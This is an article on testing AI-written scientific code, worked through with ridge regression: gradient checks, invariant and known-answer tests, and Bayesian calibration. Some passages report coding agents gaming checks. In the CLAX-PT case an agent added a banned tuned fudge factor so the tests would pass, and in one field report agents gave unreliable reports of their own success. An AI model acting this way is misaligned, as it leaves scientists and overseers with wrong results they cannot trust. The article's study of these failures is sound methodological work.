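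Shared errors were less common than poor coverage, so an agent that understands the method can still submit a wrong program because it never tested the relevant case. But the shares describe only failed submissions. Successful agents may have tested just as narrowly and happened to write correct code, so the figures can't be used to estimate how much the error rate would fall with better coverage.

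The researchers developed the category definitions partly by reading more than 20 failed trials themselves. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 then labelled every case, and GPT-6 Astra decided the 145 cases on which they did not fully agree. Agreement among the three models was 0.73 for shared errors and between 0.55 and 0.88 for the other categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The broad ranking is probably sound, but the exact percentages could change with different judges.

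A simple remedy for the late edits is to run the saved tests on the submitted file automatically. Fourteen of the 15 cases occurred in SimpleAgent, which checked that the latest run had ended without an error but not that the agent had tested the version it submitted.

### A separate coder and tester

Hamdi and colleagues also tried using different models to write the code and to test it. The coder and the tester both received the task's specification, but in separate conversations. The tester could run a compiled version of the program but could not see its source code or the coder's reasoning. The coder received written feedback and the names of the failing tests, but not the tests themselves. The tester kept its tests from one version to the next, and only it could approve a submission.

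When GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it, Pass@3 was 97.6% and Pass³ was 88.8%, the highest Pass³ in the study. With the roles reversed, Pass@3 was 91.8% and Pass³ was 84.7%.

In one trial, Astra's tests caught errors that Fable's own check had missed. Fable wrote a program for a rubber-like material and checked it against an exact solution for uniform stretching, which it matched to about eleven decimal places. Astra ran 15 tests with other loads and shapes, and seven failed. Fable corrected one formula, which left four failures. Astra then moved the whole boundary sideways, which should have moved the interior by the same amount, but the interior point ended up in the wrong place. Fable used this result to find a wrong derivative. The third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the independent evaluation.

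It is unclear how much of the high score came from using a separate tester. Hamdi and colleagues never ran Fable or Astra alone in SimpleAgent, so the pairs can only be compared with programs the two models wrote without running any code. In that setting, Fable had a Pass³ of 79.4% and Astra 68.8%. The better pair scored 9.4 points higher than Fable, but Claude Opus 5 gained 11.2 points in SimpleAgent without a separate tester, so the ability to run and revise code might explain the whole improvement. The researchers also did not match the amount of computation, and they call the experiment exploratory.

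The testers also approved 16 wrong programs in 170 trials. Fifteen came from two tasks, including the triangle formulas. Both models had written only successful tests for that task in the earlier part of the study, yet as testers they approved wrong programs in eight of ten trials. A likely reason is that the earlier instructions described what each test should check, whereas here the tester had to work that out.

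Better evidence for separation comes from Sion and April's preregistered experiment. They planted 46 faults in three small programs that remember earlier requests. Tests written by a tester in a fresh conversation caught significantly more of the faults than tests written by the agent that built the program, although the fresh tester's expected answer was occasionally wrong. Fresh testers using a different company's model caught no more faults than those using the same company's. The original programs were correct, so the experiment shows that fresh testers fill gaps in the tests, but it doesn't show that they correct a misreading shared by the code and its tests.

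Different models make many of the same mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program. Coding agents built on models from several companies wrote 48 versions, which the researchers ran on a million inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared errors are more common among accurate models and models from the same developer.

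Using several versions still helped. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. But a majority vote corrects an error only if most of the versions avoid it. If the specification never mentions a penalty, all three versions may leave it out.

Tests written by a separate agent can miss an error when that agent and the coding agent rely on the same flawed summary of the specification. *StatsClaw* (Qin and Xu, 2026) describes a system in which a planning agent reads the source material and writes separate instructions for a builder and a tester, neither of which sees the other's instructions. If the planner mixes up two formulas, both sets of instructions contain the mistake. The planner therefore restates every equation in a document that the user can check before any agent writes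 code. This check works only if the user knows the method well enough to spot a mistake.

They also report a case in which the system translated a statistics package from R to Python, and the result passed all 34 of its tests but still had bugs. When the user asked for a quality check, a reviewing agent with access to all the work found six. When users asked for bootstrap standard errors, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, one bug made the program silently return standard errors from a different method.

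### CLAX-PT

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a project in which a wrong formula passed the tests even though the expected answers came from outside the agent. Nguyen, a physicist, supervised Claude Code over 57 sessions as it built CLAX-PT, a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. The tests compared CLAX-PT's output with that of CLASS-PT, an established program for the same calculation.

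Nguyen recorded 15 problems. The agent solved ten on its own by comparing its numbers with the reference, and two more after the physicist noticed that some values were the wrong size. The remaining three needed the physicist's judgement.

One of the three was a design that could not represent the physics. It treated a damping effect as equal in all directions, when the effect depends on the angle to the line of sight. Six of the nine output curves had errors of 8% to 86%, and the agent spent 33 sessions adjusting coefficients, but each change improved one curve and worsened another. The tests showed throughout that something was wrong but did not identify the cause. A general request to reconsider the design changed nothing. Once Nguyen explained the physics, the agent rebuilt the calculation in one session, and the errors fell to 1–2%.

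The other two problems arose from one silent error. Two curves still missed the 1% target, so the agent multiplied part of a formula by a number α and searched for the value that worked best. With α = 0.27, all nine curves passed. But α had no meaning in the theory and did not appear in CLASS-PT. It compensated for a wrong formula under the test conditions, and the code would have given wrong predictions under others.

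A test could fail to catch a missing penalty in the same way. In the ridge example, the correct prediction at (1, 1) is 0.95 and the unpenalised one is 0.99. If a test checked only that point, an agent could pass it by multiplying every prediction by 0.952. At (1, −1) the program would then predict 1.90 instead of 0.18.

The project's rules had banned such "fudge factors" from the start, but the agent treated α as an ordinary parameter of an existing formula. In the same session, Nguyen asked what α corresponded to in the theory and rejected it. The physicist then identified the correct formula, which took three lines of code and needed no tuned number.

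This is a single project with one supervisor, who stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so it can't show how often such errors occur or how often a physicist's own suggestions would be wrong. The account of who solved each problem also relies partly on Nguyen's memory. However, the check that exposed α is easy to reuse. Setting α to zero pushed the errors of other curves above 1%, which showed that α was compensating for a fault elsewhere. Nguyen recommends running this check automatically on every tuned number before accepting a change, and also testing under conditions not used in the tuning.

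## Gradient checks: what they catch and what they miss

A gradient check compares a coded derivative with a numerical estimate, computed from how much the objective changes when its inputs change slightly. The estimate needs only arithmetic on the objective's values, so an agent that gets the derivative wrong won't repeat the mistake in the test. But the check can't show that the objective is right. If the agent leaves out a penalty term, the code will still pass as long as the derivative matches the incomplete objective.

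### Estimating a slope from two values

The usual estimate is the central difference, which evaluates a function f slightly to either side of a point w:

f′(w) ≈ (f(w + h) − f(w − h)) / 2h

When there are several weights, the check changes them one at a time. In the ridge example at w = (1, 1) with h = 0.01, the objective is 0.745955 when w₁ is 1.01 and 0.724155 when w₁ is 0.99. Dividing the difference, 0.0218, by 0.02 gives 1.09, the first entry of the gradient.

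The step h can be too large or too small. A Taylor expansion gives

f(w ± h) = f ± h f′ + (h²/2) f″ ± (h³/6) f‴ + …

Subtracting one version from the other cancels f and f″, which leaves a truncation error of about h²|f‴|/6. A smaller step reduces this error but increases the rounding error. If the computer stores numbers to a relative precision of ε, the difference between two nearly equal values is uncertain by about ε|f|, and dividing by the step turns this into an error of order ε|f|/h. The sum of the two errors is smallest at

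h = (3ε|f|/|f‴|)^(1/3)

When f and f‴ are of similar size, the best step is therefore near ε^(1/3). In double precision (64-bit numbers) ε is 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the best step is about 6 × 10⁻⁶ and the remaining error is roughly 10⁻¹⁰ or less. For the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−w)) at w = 1, a step of 0.1 gives a truncation error of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, and a step of 10⁻¹⁰ gives a rounding error of up to about 7 × 10⁻⁷. A step of 6 × 10⁻⁶ gives a total error near 10⁻¹¹. (The ridge objective is quadratic, so f‴ is zero and even a step of 0.01 was exact.)

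The Python libraries SciPy (in its *approx_derivative* routine) and statsmodels base their default step for central differences on ε^(1/3). Lower precision makes the check much weaker. In single precision (32-bit numbers), the best step is about 0.005 and the error is around 10⁻⁵. Mikulski and Uhl (2026), in *Derivative Computation in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, found that the best step in BF16, a 16-bit format common in deep learning, was about 0.3, which is too large to be useful.

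Noise in the objective has the same effect as low precision. If a simulation's solver stops with an error of 10⁻⁶, that error replaces ε, and the best step is about 0.01. Random batches and dropout add far more noise, so the tester has to switch them off or use the same random seed for every evaluation.

### A penalty missing from the gradient

Suppose the ridge objective includes the penalty but the hand-written gradient does not. At w = (1, 1), central differences give (1.09, 1.11), while the code returns (0.99, 1.01). Each entry is too small by 0.10, which equals λw, so the check catches the missing term.

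The same check passes at w = (0, 0) because the slope of the penalty is zero there, so both gradients are (−1.00, −0.98). Programs often start linear models from zero weights, so a check at the starting point can miss the fault. Checking at random weights of ordinary size avoids this.

Whether a gradient check catches a fault also depends on its tolerance. Testers usually divide the difference between the two derivatives by the larger of them, because an error of 0.0001 is trivial in a slope of 1 but serious in a slope of 0.0001. In the ridge example, this relative error is about 9%. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2022) suggests that errors below 1% may be acceptable in deep networks, where small errors build up from layer to layer. At that tolerance, the check would not catch the missing penalty if λ were 0.005, because the error would be only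 0.5%. PyTorch's *torch.autograd.gradcheck* is stricter by default, allowing a difference of 0.00001 plus 0.1% of the value, but it would still miss the fault at λ = 0.0005.

The simplest remedy is to raise λ for the test. The code should be correct for any λ, and with λ = 1 the missing penalty would account for half of each entry. Ben Braiek and Khomh instead recommend switching regularisation off during the check, because a strong penalty can hide an error in the rest of the gradient. This is good advice for testing the data part, but on its own it leaves the penalty untested. Testing both parts takes one check with λ = 0 and another with a large λ.

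*From Inverse Problems to Adjoint Gradients* (Kia, 2026) recommends repeating the check over many step sizes instead of relying on one tolerance. As the step shrinks, the error for a correct gradient falls and then rises again when rounding error dominates, whereas the error for a wrong gradient levels off. If the gradient is missing a regularisation term, the error levels off at a value proportional to the penalty strength.

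A related test measures how far the objective departs from the straight line that the gradient predicts:

r(h) = |L(w + hd) − L(w) − h g·d|

Here g is the coded gradient and d is the direction of the change. If g is right, halving h divides r by four. In the ridge example, when only w₁ changes, r falls from 0.000055 at h = 0.01 to 0.000014 at h = 0.005. If g is missing the penalty, the same change in h reduces r only by about half, from 0.001055 to 0.000514.

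Checking every weight takes two evaluations of the objective per weight, or two million for a model with a million weights. A directional check takes only two evaluations in total. It changes all the weights at once along a random direction d and compares the resulting slope with g·d. *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026) describes PyTorch's fast mode, which is a check of this kind. Kia considers two or three random directions enough in practice.

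A check along a single direction d can fail to detect a missing penalty, because the missing part of the slope is λ(w·d), which is zero when d is perpendicular to w. In the ridge example, the slope along d = (1, −1) is −0.02 with or without the penalty. A tester looking for a missing penalty can use d = w instead. The missing part is then λ‖w‖², which is positive unless every weight is zero. At w = (1, 1), the estimated slope is 2.20 and the faulty code gives 2.00.

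### Kinks and complex steps

Gradient checks can miss errors where a penalty has a kink. The lasso penalty, λ|w|, has a slope of −λ for negative weights and λ for positive ones, and no slope at zero. A central difference at zero gives 0 because the penalty is the same at equal distances on either side. Gradient code that omits the penalty also contributes 0 there, so the check passes.

The check can fail correct code when a weight is close to zero. With a weight of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and a step h of 6 × 10⁻⁶, the two points lie on opposite sides of the kink at zero, and the estimate is λ/2 instead of λ. PyTorch's documentation warns that its check may fail at such points even when neither derivative is wrong. Keeping every test weight much farther from zero than h solves both problems.

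Many programs can also use a complex step, which avoids subtraction and so avoids most of the rounding error. It adds a small imaginary number to the weight and reads the slope from the imaginary part of the result:

f′(w) ≈ Im f(w + ih) / h

The step can then be extremely small, and *On using the complex step method for the approximation of Fréchet derivatives* (2021) mentions 10⁻¹⁰⁰ as usable. For quadratic functions such as the ridge objective, the formula is exact for any step (*Small errors in random zeroth-order optimization are imaginary*, 2021). Evaluating a function with complex numbers may take about twice as long as with real numbers, according to *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024). Every operation in the program also has to accept complex numbers.

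Accepting them is not enough, because the function must also extend smoothly to complex numbers. SciPy warns of "bogus results" otherwise. The ridge penalty can fall into this trap, depending on how somebody writes it:

```python
pen = 0.5 * lam * (w @ w)                  # works with a complex step
pen = 0.5 * lam * np.linalg.norm(w)**2     # does not
```

The two lines agree for real weights. For complex weights, `norm` returns a real number, so the penalty contributes nothing to the imaginary part. The complex step therefore gives (0.99, 1.01) at w = (1, 1), and the check would reject the correct gradient and accept one that omits the penalty. A single comparison of the complex step with a central difference would reveal the problem.

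### Where the gradient is separate code

Gradient checks are most useful when someone has written the derivative separately from the objective. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) derives the gradient of a logistic regression by hand. That gradient agrees with finite differences to about 10⁻⁹ and with automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in the program, to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. Automatic differentiation is therefore the more precise comparison, provided it is applied to the right objective.

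Some programs need hand-written derivatives because automatic differentiation fails on part of the calculation. *GRADSOLVE* (2026), which computes gradients for large sets of differential equations, contains a solver that overwrites its own inputs. Automatic differentiation cannot trace derivatives correctly through the overwritten values, so the program has an explicit derivative rule for that step.

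Simulations often use adjoint solvers, which work backwards through the calculation and compute the whole gradient with about as much computation as one more simulation. The forward and backward solvers are separate code and can easily be inconsistent. Kia points out that a gradient with a missing regularisation term often still points downhill, so the optimiser keeps running. The user sees slow progress or a poor fit, which could equally come from a difficult problem or a bad starting point.

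Adjoint programmers also use a dot-product test, which checks that the backward solver is the transpose of the forward one. If the forward solver applies a matrix M, the dot product of Mv with u must equal that of v with Mᵀu for any vectors v and u. This test is exact apart from rounding and helps to locate an error. But it misses a missing regularisation term, because that term isn't part of M. Kia's table of common faults lists this error as passing the dot-product tests and failing the finite-difference ones.

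In *Recursive Improvement of a Differentiable Scientific Software Ecosystem*, Hou, Tan and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to add derivative code to 20 scientific packages and checked the results against finite differences, exact formulas or other independent references. In one quantum physics calculation with 144 parameters, the gradient from the new code differed from the finite-difference gradient by about one part in 10⁸. The new code took 16.5 milliseconds and finite differences took 4.57 seconds, so it makes sense to compute gradients with the new code and use finite differences only to check it. In a package for flow through porous materials, 66 of 80 cases passed, and the team skipped the other 14 because they involved hard thresholds.

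Automatic differentiation can also return a different derivative from the one the user wanted. Mikulski and Uhl describe a common shortcut for finding how each output of a neural network depends on its own input. The shortcut adds up an input's effects on all the outputs, which is harmless if each input affects only its own output. With batch normalisation, an input also affects other outputs, because each value is rescaled using the whole batch. If an input changes its own output by 3 units and another output by −1, the shortcut returns 2. A check that changes one input at a time and measures only the corresponding output gives 3. Changing the whole batch at once would give another wrong answer.

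### When the check compares the code with itself

If the penalty is missing from both the objective and the gradient, a gradient check passes at every point. At w = (1, 1), the central difference and the coded gradient are both (0.99, 1.01). A smaller step, a stricter tolerance or more directions cannot reveal the error, because the coded gradient is correct for the coded objective.

This is the usual case in programs that use automatic differentiation. If an assistant drops the penalty from such a program, runs PyTorch's check and reports that the gradients are correct, the report is true. But the check is only evidence that PyTorch can differentiate the code, which was already expected. It doesn't test whether the code includes the penalty.

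Hou and colleagues found a fault of this kind in StochKit2, a program that simulates random chemical reactions. A user had asked how the reaction rates affect a histogram with specified bins. In a small test, the histogram should have been (1, 0) with derivatives of (0, 0), but the code returned derivatives of (−0.5, 0.5) because it used its own bins instead of the requested ones. Two separate methods of differentiation gave the same wrong answer because both used the wrong bins. The team confirmed the repair by independently rebuilding the histogram from the simulator's output.

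*GRADSOLVE* takes a similar precaution. Its first checks change the inputs to a recorded calculation, which tests only whether the program differentiates that recording correctly. It therefore also compares the gradient with finite differences from a separate, more accurate solution of the equations.

### Testing the gradient against the specification

A gradient check can detect a missing penalty if the expected value comes from the specification. For ridge regression there are at least three ways to do this.

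**The penalty difference.** The tester calls the gradient function twice at the same weights, once with the intended λ and once with λ = 0. The first result minus the second must equal λw, except that the intercept's entry should be zero if the method leaves the intercept unpenalised. With λ = 0.1 and w = (1, 1), the correct code gives (1.09, 1.11) − (0.99, 1.01) = (0.10, 0.10). A gradient function that ignores `lam` gives (0, 0), whether or not the objective ignores it too. If the program has no gradient function, the tester can subtract the objectives instead, which should differ by (λ/2)‖w‖², or 0.10.

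This test can't detect a mistake in the scale of the data part. If the code sums the squared errors instead of averaging them as specified, the difference is still λw, even though the penalty is 100 times too weak relative to the data.

**The gradient at the fitted solution.** At the minimum of the penalised objective the whole gradient is zero, so the data part must equal −λw:

(1/n) Xᵀ(Xw − y) = −λw

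In the ridge example, the correct weights are (0.5646, 0.3828) to four decimal places. At those weights, the data part of the gradient is (−0.0565, −0.0383), which is −0.1 times the weights, as the specification requires. At the unpenalised solution, (1.50, −0.50), the data part is zero, but the specification requires (−0.15, 0.05).

This test needs only the data and the fitted weights, so it works on a function such as the shortened `fit_ridge`, which has no gradient to check. It can also recover the penalty strength that the program applied, which is −(w·g)/‖w‖², where g is the data part of the gradient. The table shows the results of the tests on several faults, assuming 100 observations and an intended λ of 0.1.

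| Fault | Plain gradient check | Penalty difference | λ recovered from the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty missing from the gradient only | Fails, except at zero weights | Fails | 0 |
| Penalty missing from objective and gradient | Passes | Fails | 0 |
| Errors summed instead of averaged | Passes | Passes | 0.001 |
| Errors averaged, but an old λ of 10 kept | Passes | Fails | 10 |
| `fit_ridge` rewritten with `lstsq` | Nothing to check | Nothing to check | 0 |
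| `Ridge(alpha=0.1)` from scikit-learn | Nothing to check | Nothing to check | 0.001 |

The tester has to write the data part from the specification rather than copy it from the program. If the test and the program both omit the division by n, the test recovers λ = 0.1 even though the weights are wrong.

The fit must also have converged. If the optimiser stops early, the remaining gradient can be larger than λw, particularly when λ is small. Large neural networks rarely reach a point where the gradient is zero, so this test suits regressions and similar models better. With a lasso penalty, the data part of the gradient should equal −λ for each positive weight and λ for each negative one. For each weight that is exactly zero, it should lie between −λ and λ.

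Ben Braiek and Khomh suggest a cruder test for neural networks, in which you train on a tiny batch and check whether the loss falls smoothly almost to zero. They treat a loss below 0.00001 as a sign of missing regularisation. In linear regression, for example, two weights can normally fit two observations perfectly, but a ridge penalty prevents this. The test can reveal that a penalty is missing, but it doesn't measure the strength of one that is present.

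When the penalty is set in the optimiser, the objective doesn't include it, so the tester has to examine an update. If the outcomes are chosen so that the current weights fit them perfectly (y = Xw), the data gradient is zero and only the penalty can move the weights. The table shows one step from weights of (1, 0.5), with a step size η of 0.1, λ = 0.1 and a newly created optimiser. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is plain gradient descent on batches of data.

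| Method | Expected update | Weights after one step |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | w | (1, 0.5) |
| SGD with an L2 penalty | (1 − ηλ)w | (0.99, 0.495) |
| AdamW in PyTorch | (1 − ηλ)w | (0.99, 0.495) |
| AdamW without the step size in the decay | (1 − λ)w | (0.90, 0.45) |
| Adam with an L2 penalty | w − η·sign(w) | (0.90, 0.40) |

Adam with an L2 penalty subtracts the same amount from both weights because it divides the penalty's gradient by that gradient's own size. The test needs two weights of different sizes because the last two rows are the same for the first weight. SGD and AdamW give the same result for both weights and differ only when the data gradient is not zero.

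If the tester sets the gradient by hand in PyTorch, it must be an array of zeros. PyTorch's optimisers skip any parameter that has no gradient, so if the gradient were missing, the weights would stay at (1, 0.5) and the penalty would seem absent.

For Adam, this step confirms that a penalty exists but not how strong it is, because almost any positive λ gives the same result. To find the strength, the tester can supply a small data gradient that opposes the penalty. With a weight of 1 and λ = 0.1, a data gradient of −0.09 leaves a total gradient of 0.01, and the weight falls to 0.90. A data gradient of −0.11 leaves −0.01, and the weight rises to 1.10. If both happen when each test starts with a new optimiser, λ lies between 0.09 and 0.11.

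## Invariant and known-answer tests that expose a missing term

Most gradient-based tests need a gradient function or an optimiser. Invariant and known-answer tests only run the program on chosen inputs and examine the results, so they also work on a function like the shortened `fit_ridge`. Whether they detect a missing penalty depends on which property they check.

### Properties that hold with or without the penalty

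Shuffling the rows of the data should leave the weights unchanged, swapping the two columns should swap the two weights, and the function should return one weight per feature. Ridge regression and ordinary least squares both have these properties, so `fit_ridge` passes all three tests before and after the edit that removes its penalty. The generic checks that coding agents run on their own programs often miss errors for the same reason.

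A falling loss doesn't prove that training code is correct either. *TTrace* (2025), which describes a tool for finding silent errors in large training runs, gives an example where a faulty program's loss stays close to the correct program's for many steps.

Simple properties are still worth testing, because other faults break them. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes a library of 18 quick checks for neural networks. One check replaces a single item in a batch and confirms that the outputs for the other items stay the same. GCViT, an image classifier in the widely used library timm, failed this check because its code mixed information from different images. Its output for one image therefore depended on the other images in the batch, and nobody could have seen this from the loss or the accuracy. But none of the 18 checks tests for a missing penalty. One confirms that the network can fit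 a single batch closely, which is easier without a penalty.

### Invariant tests that fail without the penalty

The simplest useful test fits the model with several values of λ. The overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) must fall as λ rises. In the ridge example it is 1.58 at λ = 0, 0.68 at λ = 0.1 and 0.47 at λ = 1, but if the penalty is missing, it stays at 1.58 for every λ.

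A similar rule holds for other penalties. Suppose a program minimises F(w) + λP(w), where F is the misfit and P is the penalty before multiplying by λ. Let w_a and w_b be the best weights for two penalty strengths a < b. Each is at least as good as the other at its own strength:

F(w_a) + aP(w_a) ≤ F(w_b) + aP(w_b)
F(w_b) + bP(w_b) ≤ F(w_a) + bP(w_a)

Adding the two lines and cancelling F leaves (b − a)(P(w_b) − P(w_a)) ≤ 0, so P cannot increase when λ increases. The first line then implies that the misfit cannot fall. In the ridge example, the mean squared error on the training data rises from 0.245 to 0.264 and then to 0.375. The argument assumes that the program finds the true minimum, so it suits regressions better than large neural networks.

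The test should check the overall size of the weights, not each weight separately. In the example, the second weight rises from 0.24 to 0.38 as λ increases from 0.03 to 0.1, even though the penalty is working correctly.

Another test changes the units of a feature. Converting the first column from centimetres to millimetres multiplies every value in it by ten. Ordinary least squares divides that column's weight by ten, so its predictions stay the same. Ridge predictions change, because a smaller weight now has the same effect on the prediction and is penalised less. At the point (1, −1), which becomes (10, −1) in the new units, the ridge prediction changes from 0.18 to 1.15, while the least-squares prediction stays at 2.00.

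The test therefore has to check that the prediction changes, whereas most invariant tests check that a result stays the same. If the program standardises its columns before fitting, the correct ridge prediction doesn't change either, so this test would wrongly report an error.

Neither test detects a penalty with the wrong scale. If the code sums the squared errors instead of averaging them, with 100 observations, the sizes still fall across the three values of λ, from 1.58 to 1.47 to 1.00. Duplicating every row of the data detects this fault, because the weights should stay the same but will change if the errors are summed. With λ = 0.1, the first weight in the faulty version moves from 1.41 to 1.45. A program with no penalty also passes this test, because duplicating the rows doesn't change its weights.

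Code can also penalise an intercept that the method leaves unpenalised. The example can't reveal this error because its outcome has mean zero, so the best intercept is zero either way. Adding 100 to every outcome should raise every prediction by 100, but if the code penalises the intercept with λ = 0.1, the predictions rise by only 100/1.1, or about 90.9.

### Known answers for ridge regression

A tester can work out the simplest known answer on paper. Take two observations of one feature, x = 1 with y = 1 and x = −1 with y = −1, and set λ = 1. The objective is ½(1 − w)² + ½w², which is smallest at w = 0.5. Code that omits the penalty returns 1, and code that sums the squared errors instead of averaging them returns 2/3, so the wrong answer helps identify the fault. The test needs at least two observations because the sum and average of a single error are the same.

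For realistic data, the closed formula is w = (XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy/n, where I is the identity matrix. In the worked example it gives (0.5646, 0.3828).

The same weights also come from ordinary least squares on an enlarged data set. The tester adds one row per feature, with √(nλ) in that feature's column, zeros in the others and an outcome of zero. With 100 observations and λ = 0.1, the extra rows are (3.16, 0) and (0, 3.16). Each adds nλ times one squared weight to the total squared error, which becomes

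‖y − Xw‖² + nλ‖w‖² = 2n L(w)

Minimising this is the same as minimising the ridge objective. The code is short:

```python
def test_fit_ridge(X, y, lam=0.1):
    n, p = X.shape
    X_aug = np.vstack([X, np.sqrt(n * lam) * np.eye(p)])
    y_aug = np.concatenate([y, np.zeros(p)])
    expected = np.linalg.lstsq(X_aug, y_aug, rcond=None)[0]
    assert np.allclose(fit_ridge(X, y, lam), expected)
```

The assistant that switched `fit_ridge` to `lstsq` could have kept the penalty by adding these rows.

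The table applies the tests to several errors that remove or change the penalty, again with 100 observations and an intended λ of 0.1. The first row covers a penalty that the code leaves out, computes but never adds, or omits from the gradient, as well as a dropped log-prior. It assumes the optimiser runs until it converges.

| Fault | Weights shrink as λ rises | Rescaling a column changes the prediction | Duplicating rows changes nothing | Matches the closed formula |
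|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty has no effect on the fit | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Errors summed, or `Ridge(alpha=lam)` | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Old λ of 10 written into the code | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Moved into AdamW, full batches | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Intercept penalised too | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes, because the data have mean zero |

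Testing against the closed formula catches the most errors, but a tester who forgets the n in √(nλ) will approve a program with the same mistake. The invariant tests depend less on such details, so it makes sense to use both.

### How independent a known answer has to be

When there is no closed formula, the known answer usually comes from another program, which may be only partly independent of the code being tested. *Integrating Slides, Mathematics, and Simulation in One Page* (2026) describes such a case, involving interactive web pages for engineering courses. The developer recomputed the pages' values in Python, but noted that a second program by the same person "cannot exclude a shared error". A colleague then ran a check in MATLAB on another computer without seeing the values on the pages, and a script compared the results using a rule fixed in advance. But the developer had prepared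 the MATLAB files, and two of the quantities reused the same numerical scheme.

Comparing code with an expert's program can reveal errors that running the code does not. In *LQCDMASTER*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 70 tasks in lattice quantum chromodynamics, which calculates the behaviour of quarks on a grid of points in space and time. All 70 programs ran, and 63 agreed to about twelve decimal places with programs that experts had written for the same data and settings. Three differed only by an overall sign convention, and four were wrong.

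The four wrong programs had passed both the automatic checks and the test run. All four were in the hardest category, particles made of three quarks, where only 10 of the 15 programs matched the experts' results. If success had meant only that a program ran, the success rate in this category would also have been 100%.

Gao and colleagues also used the agent for a calculation that nobody had published. No reference program existed, so they wrote one independently, and its results agreed with the agent's within statistical uncertainty. This is a weaker check than agreement to twelve decimal places, because the effect of a small missing term could be smaller than the uncertainty.

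*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a July 2026 field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues that was led by OpenAI researchers, covers a wider range of projects. It describes eight cases in which agents maintained, sped up or rewrote scientific software, mostly in biology. The agents worked best when people could compare the results with an external reference, and the agents' own reports of success were unreliable. In seven of the eight projects, people put much of their effort into designing the tests. The contributors chose and reported their own cases, so the report can't show how often agents succeed.

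In one case, the test itself was wrong. An early check in a project that inserts mutations into genetic data reported an imbalance that wasn't there, because of how the check sampled the data. The agent responded by changing the program. When a known-answer test fails, someone therefore has to find out whether the test or the program is wrong before changing either.

### Bayesian models: running without data

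A Bayesian program combines a prior with data to produce a posterior, the distribution of plausible weights after seeing the data. Without data, the posterior must equal the prior. The tester can pass in an empty table or switch off the likelihood, then compare the program's draws with the prior in the specification.

With a ridge penalty and no data, each weight should have mean zero and standard deviation τ. If the code adds the prior twice, the standard deviation is 0.71τ. If the code omits the prior, there is no distribution to draw from, and the weights drift further the longer the sampler runs. For example, a simple sampler that proposes random steps with a standard deviation of 0.1 would accept every step. A weight would typically be about 10 from its starting point after 10,000 steps, and about 100 after a million.

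This test is quick and directly exposes a dropped prior. It doesn't check how the program uses the data, and it doesn't work where the specification gives a weight a flat prior.

### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration tests the prior, the likelihood and the sampler together. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, describe the procedure:

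1. Draw a set of "true" weights from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set from the model with those weights.
3. Run the program on the simulated data to get, say, 99 posterior draws.
4. Count how many of the draws are below the true value. This rank is between 0 and 99.
5. Repeat many times and plot the ranks.

If everything is correct, every rank is equally likely and the plot is flat. The simulator in the first two steps must be separate from the program under test. Writing the simulator requires stating a prior that can be sampled, since nobody can draw a random number from an infinitely wide flat prior.

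It is well known that a program that ignores the data and returns the prior can pass this procedure. It passes if the tester ranks only the weights, because its draws come from the same distribution as the true weights. Modrák and colleagues recommend also ranking the likelihood of the data, which exposed this fault after a handful of simulations. Smaller faults are harder to find. When a program ignored one of 20 data points, ranking the likelihood of the whole data set gave little sign of the fault even after 1,000 simulations, while ranking the likelihood of the ignored point revealed it fairly quickly.

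Rank tests can miss a dropped ridge penalty, even when they also rank the likelihood. Suppose the noise level is known and the program omits the Gaussian prior that corresponds to the penalty. Its posterior is centred on the least-squares estimate, and its spread exactly matches that of the estimate's error. The true weight is equally likely to have any rank in this posterior, whatever prior it came from, so the ranks of each weight are uniformly distributed. The ranks of the likelihood are uniform for the same reason. A tester could follow the usual advice, run thousands of simulations and wrongly conclude that the program is correct.

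Ranking the sum of squared weights exposes the fault. In the ridge example, the squares of the true weights add up to 2τ² on average, while those of the faulty program's draws add up to about 22τ², so the true value ranks near the bottom far too often. The sum of squares works here because of a theorem by Modrák and colleagues, which shows that ranking the ratio of the correct posterior to the program's posterior always reveals a difference between them. If only the prior is missing, then for any one data set the ratio depends on the weights only through the prior, and a Gaussian prior depends only on the sum of squares. For other priors, the tester can rank the log-prior.

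A flat plot also can't show that the model suits real data, and an uneven plot doesn't identify which part is wrong.

### The bayesm rewrite

One case collected by Li and colleagues tested these methods on an agent's work. GPT-5.2 rewrote bayesm, an R package for Bayesian models in marketing, in Rust. The project's acceptance rule allowed average weights to differ by at most a quarter of a posterior standard deviation. The basic rewrite passed, but two extensions had faults.

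The first extension copied a package that models customers' preferences with decision trees. The package ties the shrinkage of the tree effects to the scale of each coefficient, but the agent used one fixed constant for every coefficient. Some of the penalty remained, but this error is closer to the ridge example than the wrong default setting in the r2py translation is.

In the faulty version, 11 of the 14 coefficients had average values outside the permitted difference, even though its predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the original's. Trying other values of the constant did not help, because no single value can suit coefficients of different scales. After the repair, changing the old constant no longer affected how much variation the model explained. Checking for this is a simple invariant test that the new rule has replaced the constant.

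The second extension added a sampler that chooses its step sizes from the variance of each parameter, but the agent's code supplied one divided by the variance. Models whose parameters had similar variances still passed the comparison of averages, because another setting compensated for the error. The fault appeared in a model where one parameter's distribution was about nine times as wide as the others.

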